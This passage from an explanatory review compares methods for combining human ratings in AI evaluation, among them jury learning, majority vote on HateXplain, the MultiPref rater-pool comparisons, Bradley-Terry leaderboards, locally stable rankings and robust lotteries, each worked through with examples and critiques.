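In simulations with known true labels, STABLEVAL's rankings were more stable than majority vote's and as stable as Dawid-Skene's, but Dawid-Skene estimated the systems' true scores more accurately. In Bonagiri and colleagues' own results, STABLEVAL's error was about 19% larger than majority vote's when each item had three ratings, a common number in practice. This contradicts their statement that STABLEVAL's scores were consistently more accurate than majority vote's.

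Partial credit is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about a factual question, but STABLEVAL assumes that each item has one true quality level, so it can discount a principled minority just as Dawid-Skene does. Stable rankings don't rule this out, since a method that always ignored the clinicians could produce very stable rankings. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that a model like theirs could hide genuine minority perspectives if people misapply it.

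### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed making the choice of raters explicit. The person building a classifier, such as a filter for toxic comments, chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men. A model then predicts how individual raters from the dataset would judge a new comment, using the comment's text and each rater's past ratings and demographic details. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of these averages.

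In the clinic's example, a jury with four seats for each group would give A an average of 3.6 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 6.4 votes out of 12, B 7.6 and C 7.8. This is equivalent to weighting the groups equally. Jury learning leaves the choice of weights to its user, but makes that choice visible and easy to change. The user can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, or adapt the jury to the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

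Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on about 108,000 social media comments that around 17,000 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that made one prediction per comment. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version without individual raters' identities had an error of 0.81, so a large part of the improvement came from using those identities in addition to group membership.

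Eighteen moderators of online communities were also asked to choose juries, and 16 of their responses could be analysed. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment shows that the choice of jury affects the results, but not that the new classifications were better. The jurors' votes were also predictions, and the people they represented never saw the comments.

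Later work has improved the predictions on some tasks. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that chooses among specialised parts partly by raters' demographics. On five datasets, jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on toxicity, even though that test apparently used the same comments as the original experiment. This may be because only 40% of the raters in the test also appeared in the training data. The new model predicted toxicity ratings best for every demographic group, but it did worse on DICES-350, where demographics are weak predictors of how people rate.

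In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) lets simulated jurors vote on which of several answers a chatbot should give. A small model of each juror's preferences ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman tried four voting rules on three questions, with jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. All four rules chose the same answer in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the centuries were mixed. Three questions are too few to generalise from, but the pattern makes sense, because the choice of voting rule matters more when jurors disagree more.

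*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses the word "jury" differently, to mean a panel of judge models that a program selects for their predicted reliability. Such a panel may give more accurate scores, but it doesn't represent any group of people.

### What majority vote removes in HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies what is lost when three votes become one label. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 of the test posts. For 405 of those 950 (42.6%), the split was only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

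Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates on the line between hate and offence, because people draw it in different places. Many disagreements were between those two labels, but in the other 57.4%, at least one rater chose "normal". The statistical test they cite shows that disagreement was more common for offensive posts than for the other two kinds, but it doesn't test whether the line between hate and offence produced more disagreement than expected.

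The raters also highlighted the words that explained their choice, which helps to rule out careless reading. Among pairs of raters who split between hate and offence, 58.2% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some highlighted exactly the same words. These raters seem to have noticed the same things in the post but judged them differently.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of a classifier. The first learned from the majority labels, the second learned from the split of votes, and the third predicted each rater's label separately and averaged the predictions. All three were right about 80% of the time on posts where the raters had agreed. On disputed posts, the first two were right about 58% of the time and the third was right about 55% of the time. The majority-label version had an average confidence of 71% when it was wrong about posts on the line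 between hate and offence, compared with 50% for the version that predicted raters separately. This high confidence in wrong labels is the clearest harm in the study, because a moderator has little reason to check a label given with high confidence.

The accuracy figures are less informative, because a prediction appears to count as right if it matches the majority label. If 55% of people would call a post hateful, a majority of three raters will do so only 57% of the time. No classifier can reliably predict a label that depends so much on chance, and a classifier that represented the minority well would score lower on this measure.

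With three raters per post, a two-to-one split could come from a difference in values or from one rater's mistake. HateXplain also has no information about the raters' backgrounds. The study can therefore show that majority vote removes a lot of disagreement, but not that it removes the values of any particular minority.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between "hate" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5. Small disagreements between raters could then be recorded as small differences in score. But a site that removes hate speech would still have to decide what score is high enough for removal.

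### Publishing the disagreement

An evaluator can avoid choosing an aggregation rule by publishing the distribution of ratings, such as "62% approve, 38% don't". Other researchers can then test whether a model predicts the whole distribution and not just the majority rating. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared tasks in which teams run this test, using measures such as the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual distributions.

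Kohli tested how many raters it takes to produce a useful distribution by training models on a language task for which 100 people had judged each item. About ten raters per item gave most of the possible improvement in matching the distributions, but the models learned which items people disagreed about only with 20 to 50.

A pooled distribution can also hide differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that reverses these figures predicts the overall 50–50 split exactly but is wrong by 60 points for each group. In the clinic's example, B and C have similar pooled approval (62% and 58.5%), and only separate scores show that C divides the groups far more.

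Publishing one score per group solves that problem, but someone still has to decide how to act on the scores. The chatbot can send only one answer, and a safety test eventually has to pass or fail a model. Gordon and colleagues similarly argue that people making decisions with classifiers need to know who disagrees and why, not just how many. Without a recommended rule, a busy reader who sees three scores may average them, giving the groups equal weight without considering whether that is appropriate.

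The clinic can name a default rule before it collects any ratings, so that nobody can pick the rule that produces a favourite answer. For example, it could let clinicians exclude unsafe answers and let patients choose among the rest, which would exclude A and choose C over B by 0.90 to 0.70. The clinic can also publish each group's scores separately. A hospital that wanted an answer with at least 60% approval from every group could then use those scores to choose B.

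## Does the choice of raters change which model ranks first?

The clinic's rule settles one item at a time, whereas a leaderboard combines results from thousands of items. Two groups can disagree about many items and still rank the models in the same order, because a model that loses votes on some items may gain votes on others. MultiPref is one of the few datasets that can show how often this happens. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 comparisons between two replies, and two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject judged each comparison.

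### Opposite winners, same ranking

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used MultiPref to rank the same six models twice, once from the experts' ratings and once from the crowdworkers'. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, which left no majority, so Jha compared the two groups' labels mainly on the 2,885 items where the raters within each group agreed.

The pools labelled 23.6% of these items differently. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool called a tie where the other picked a winner. Yet all six models kept the same rank when Jha switched from one pool to the other.

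The choice of raters also left the ranking unchanged in MT-Bench, the older set of chatbot comparisons, which covered a different set of six models. The two pools were the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts. Of the 246 items on which each pool agreed internally, the two pools labelled 30.5% differently and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

Two pools of raters can disagree on many comparisons and still give a model the same win rate, because opposite verdicts can cancel out. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons and the pools name opposite winners in 92 of them. If switching pools turns 46 of the model's losses into wins and 46 of its wins into losses, its win rate stays the same. If 60 losses become wins and 32 wins become losses, its win rate rises by 2.8 percentage points, which changes the ranking only if another model is that close. In MultiPref, switching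 from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

Jha argues that 9.2% is a minimum because people agree more easily about easy items. But the 9.2% is about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the dataset, and two raters per pool are too few to show what either pool thought about most of the other comparisons.

To use those remaining items in a ranking, Jha needed a rule for split votes. Four of the five possible rules left the ranking unchanged, but the fifth moved four of the six models. Jha dismisses that rule as hypothetical and attributes its effect to a quirk of the data, in which the second reply won far more often than the first. That may be right, but this minor decision about ties still moved more models than replacing all the raters did.

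### How much of this is expertise?

Jha didn't compare two samples from the same pool, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from expertise. Two pairs of crowdworkers would also sometimes disagree with each other.

They could disagree a lot. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical opinions, and on every item 80% of each pool prefer the first reply and 20% the second. Two people from one pool both choose the first reply 64% of the time and both choose the second 4% of the time. When both pairs agree internally, the chance that they name opposite winners is

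2 × 0.64 × 0.04 ÷ 0.68² = 11%

That is more than the 9.2% Jha found, even with no difference between the pools. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.268 between individual raters in MultiPref, so personal differences this large are plausible.

Some real difference between the pools probably remains. By a rough calculation, chance variation in individual ratings would shift each model's win rate by about one percentage point even if the pools were identical. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. However, MultiPref had only 227 raters, and a few busy ones with unusual tastes could account for part of the shifts.

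Researchers could use MultiPref to check whether expertise matters. If it does, an expert should disagree with a crowdworker more often than with the other expert on the same item. A new study could recruit four people from each pool for every item, split them into pairs, and measure how often two pairs from the same pool pick opposite winners.

### From six models to twenty

Six models are few compared with the dozens on public leaderboards. To estimate what would happen on a longer leaderboard, Jha spread more models evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points, and assumed that changing the raters would shift their win rates as much as it shifted those of the original six. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha treated that gain as a normally distributed random number with a standard deviation of 2.6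 points, independent from model to model.

The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to first place.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves | Chance that the top two swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 0.34 |

On a leaderboard of 20 models, changing the raters would almost certainly alter the ranking, but it might only swap the models in 14th and 15th place. The top two would keep their order about two-thirds of the time.

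These figures are less precise than they look. Jha trusts them because the formula gives 28.1% for six models and repeatedly resampling the real items gives 28.2%. But the formula assumed equal gaps of 4.0 points, while the actual gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. By Jha's own calculation, the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that at least one model moved must have been 38% or higher. Applied to the actual gaps, the formula gives about 60%. The match is therefore a coincidence, and the formula may exaggerate how easily models move.

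The standard deviation is also estimated from only six shifts, one for each model. If the true value were 1.2 points instead of 1.9, which six shifts are too few to rule out, the chance of some movement among ten models would fall from 86% to about 58%. For 20 models it would still be above 99%. Models on real leaderboards also tend to be bunched together, which makes swaps more likely. The general conclusion that long leaderboards are sensitive to their raters is therefore much more reliable than any of the specific probabilities.

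### Which pool do judge models agree with?

A stable ranking doesn't help people who use individual labels, for example to check a judge model. Jha tested three open-weight judge models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three matched the crowdworkers' labels more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A company could therefore report higher agreement between its judge and humans by using crowdworkers instead of experts.

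The effect is less certain than these figures suggest, because they cover only the items on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever reply it saw first. In the analysis Jha chose beforehand, which used every item, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could have been due to chance. The judges also reversed their verdicts on 24–45% of items when the replies swapped places, which is a much bigger problem than their leaning towards one pool.

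The result also does not show that the judges share the crowd's values, because any judge will match the experts less often if the experts' labels are noisier. Jha considered this explanation and withdrew it because, if it were right, the most consistent judge should show the largest gap, and that judge showed the smallest. But three judges are too few to rule it out.

### One quality score for everyone

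Jha simply averaged each model's results. Most public leaderboards fit a Bradley-Terry model instead, because each visitor compares only a few of the models. It assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time, and one ahead by 1 wins 73%. A computer searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of score.

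The model can rank two systems even if no one has compared them directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, it predicts that A would beat C in 69%. This is useful on a site like LMArena (renamed Arena in January 2026), where visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. By February 2026 the site had 104 models and more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the requests were in French. Its Bradley-Terry ranking combines these votes with visitors' reactions to individual messages.

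The formula has a score for each model but nothing for the voter, so it treats everyone as the same average person. In an invented example, 70% of students prefer model X to model Y, but only 40% of other adults do. If students cast half the votes, X wins 55% of them and ranks first. If students cast a quarter, X wins 47.5% and Y ranks first. The ranking changes when the students' share falls below a third, although neither the models nor anyone's opinion has changed. (Age was the characteristic that divided people most in *HUMAINE*, so this is a realistic worry.)

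compar:IA could face this problem soon. Schools and universities already use it widely, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national course on digital skills. The site requires no account, which makes it easy to use but leaves nobody able to separate the students' votes from everyone else's. Termignon and colleagues say openly that the mix of requests, the user population and self-selection all influence the ranking, and they call it indicative. The site's own explanation, compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, warns that it reflects users' subjective preferences and not factual accuracy.

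### A 40% bloc whose favourite comes last

Even perfect comparison data on every pair of models can hide the preferences of a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary populations who rank six models, A to F.

| Population | Rankings, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | 60% of people: ABCDEF. 40% of people: FEDCBA |
| Second | 10% of people each: ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

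In both populations, raters prefer the model whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet by 60 to 40 in every pair. For example, 60% of the first population prefer A to F, and six of the ten rankings in the second population put A above F. A Bradley-Terry model uses only these totals, so it ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F for both populations.

In the second population, anyone who tries the top three models will find their favourite among them. But in the first, 40% of people will find the three models they like least, and their favourite ranks last.

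Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test for this from the theory of committee elections. A list of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model left off the list, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to everything on the list. The idea is that a third of the users have a reasonable claim to one place in three. For the list A, B, C, the limit is 33.3%:

- In the first population, 40% of people prefer F to A, B and C. That is over the limit, so the list fails. (D and E also break the limit.)
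- In the second population, everyone's favourite is A, B or C, so nobody prefers D, E or F to all three. The list passes.

Moving F up to third place would fix the first population's list. The top three would then be A, B and F. Each person's favourite is either A or F, so nobody would prefer C, D or E to all three.

Haghtalab and colleagues require the top two models in a ranking to pass the test, then the top three, and so on. A list of one model always passes because its limit is 100%, which nothing can exceed. Local stability therefore protects minorities lower down the leaderboard but doesn't affect which model ranks first.

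Their algorithm chooses some models that suit many users, sets those users aside, and then chooses more models for the rest. They prove that it comes within a constant factor of local stability, but the limit is about 16/*k* instead of 1/*k* for a list of fixed length, and about 64/*k* for a complete ranking. For the top ten of a complete ranking, the limit is 64/10, which is more than 100%, so the proof gives no guarantee there.

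The case for using the method therefore depends on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of request on LMArena. For each category, they created a type of user whose typical ranking was the Bradley-Terry ranking for those requests, and let individual users vary around it. When users stayed close to their type, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it never failed. Two versions of the new method passed for every length of list. In the paper's sample rankings, every method ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first.

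These simulated users represent kinds of request, so the failures show that different tasks favour different models, but not that people with different values prefer different models. The method can't run on LMArena's existing votes because it has to choose which models each person compares next. In the simulations, it needed tens of thousands of users. Half of them made at most 5 comparisons in one version and at most 24 in the other, but the busiest made 45 and 95 respectively.

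### Lotteries instead of rankings

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces rankings with maximal lotteries. A lottery here is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of using model 1 and a 30% chance of using model 2. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any single model or any other lottery. If one model beats every other, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%.

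Their example has three models and two groups of users. The original gives margins (wins minus losses as a share of comparisons), which the table converts into votes.

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 and model 2 | 80% prefer model 1 | 80% prefer model 1 |
| Model 2 and model 3 | 80% prefer model 2 | 80% prefer model 2 |
| Model 1 and model 3 | 80% prefer model 1 | 80% prefer model 3 |

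Model 1 is the clear winner among English speakers. The Spanish speakers' votes form a cycle, in which each model beats one of the others and loses to the other. This can happen if each comparison involves different requests. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a cycle, but the maximal lottery handles it by giving each model a probability of one third.

When an evaluator pools the groups, a small change in their shares of the vote can sharply change the probabilities. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and gets a probability of 100%. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the probabilities become about 49.5% for model 1, 1% for model 2 and 49.5% for model 3. A maximal lottery can therefore be even more sensitive than a ranking to the mix of raters.

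Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery is designed to prevent this. It uses each model with a probability chosen to give the best worst-case result over every opponent and every mixture of groups that the evaluator considers plausible. If any mixture is possible, the lottery in this example uses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. It wins at least 40% of the time in both groups against any opponent, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

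Khalaf and colleagues tried this on LMArena votes for 23 models, grouping voters by the language of their requests: English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The maximal lottery included only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, robust lotteries did better in the worst-served groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones. Their win rates also fell less between the votes used to choose them and the held-out votes. The drop was about 2 percentage points for the most cautious robust lottery and about 6 for the maximal lottery.

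The evidence that language groups prefer different models is weaker. Khalaf and colleagues list the five pairs of models on which groups disagreed most. The first pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, received 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. With so few votes, chance alone would produce some reversals among the 253 possible pairs. Language was also the only information about voters in the dataset, and it is a rough guide to their culture or values.

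A lottery is poorly suited to a clinic that wants to buy one chatbot, but the clinic could use the models in the robust lottery as a shortlist. A service that offers several models could assign them to users at random in the lottery's proportions. If it knows that a user speaks Spanish, though, it would do better to offer the model that Spanish speakers prefer.

### Letting readers choose the weights

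Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, let leaderboard readers choose the weighting. They sorted about 136,000 LMArena votes from 2025 by the topic of the request and built a tool in which people select topics, give some double weight, and see how the ranking changes.

The requests behind these votes were far from a balanced sample of what people need. About 30% concerned software development and AI. Over 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of these comparisons. Another 205 asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

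Rankings for some topics closely matched the overall ranking, but others did not. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing and analysis, although none was in the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1, which was 19th overall, came first in mathematics. These models are now old, but a current leaderboard with a similar mix of requests would have the same weakness.

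Ten people with experience of AI used the tool to choose a model for a particular use, such as a tutoring chatbot. Several excluded subtopics that didn't suit their users. One ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from very few votes. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether they chose better models than they would have from an ordinary leaderboard.

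The weights in this tool apply to requests, not raters. A clinic could give medical questions all the weight, but the votes would still come from LMArena's visitors, about whom it would know almost nothing. Changing the weights also would not correct errors that are common among these visitors. On mathematical questions where judge models found exactly one of the two answers correct, visitors chose the correct one only 74% of the time.

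Reweighting a leaderboard by rater requires information about who the raters are. Scale AI, a company that supplies human-rated data, says it verifies the country, education, profession, language and age of each user of its SEAL Showdown leaderboard, so that readers can see rankings from people like themselves. It reports that profession significantly affects the rankings, and that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models for coding. But people in different professions also ask for different things. Doctors on the platform, for instance, ask about clinical treatment, while other people ask about fitness and self-diagnosis. As in HUMAINE, different preferences could come from different requests.

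Adjustable weights also make it easier to cheat. A company that tries enough combinations may well find one that ranks its own model first, and can advertise that result. Jung and colleagues warn that users' settings may reflect narrow goals or organisational biases. As with the clinic's default rule, the remedy is to choose the weights before seeing any results.

### The price of each method

All the alternatives need richer data than a Bradley-Terry leaderboard, and each gives up something that makes an ordinary ranking easy to use.

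| Method | Data it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A few votes from each of many people, with no information about them | Any sign of a large minority with different preferences |
| Locally stable ranking | Several comparisons from each person, which the platform chooses as it goes | The simple meaning of a place: third no longer means third best on average |
| Robust lottery | A group label for every vote, and enough votes on each pair in every group | The ranking itself |
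| Reader-chosen weights | A topic or group label for every vote, and enough votes under each label | A common result that everyone can quote |

The clinic could start more simply by having psychiatrists and former patients rate the same replies from the chatbots it is considering, then ranking the chatbots separately for each group. If one chatbot comes first in both rankings by a clear margin, the clinic can choose it without deciding how much weight each group deserves. If the groups have different favourites, the clinic should check whether the groups' ratings differ more than those of two random halves of the same group would. It needs to decide whose favourite to buy only if the difference is larger.
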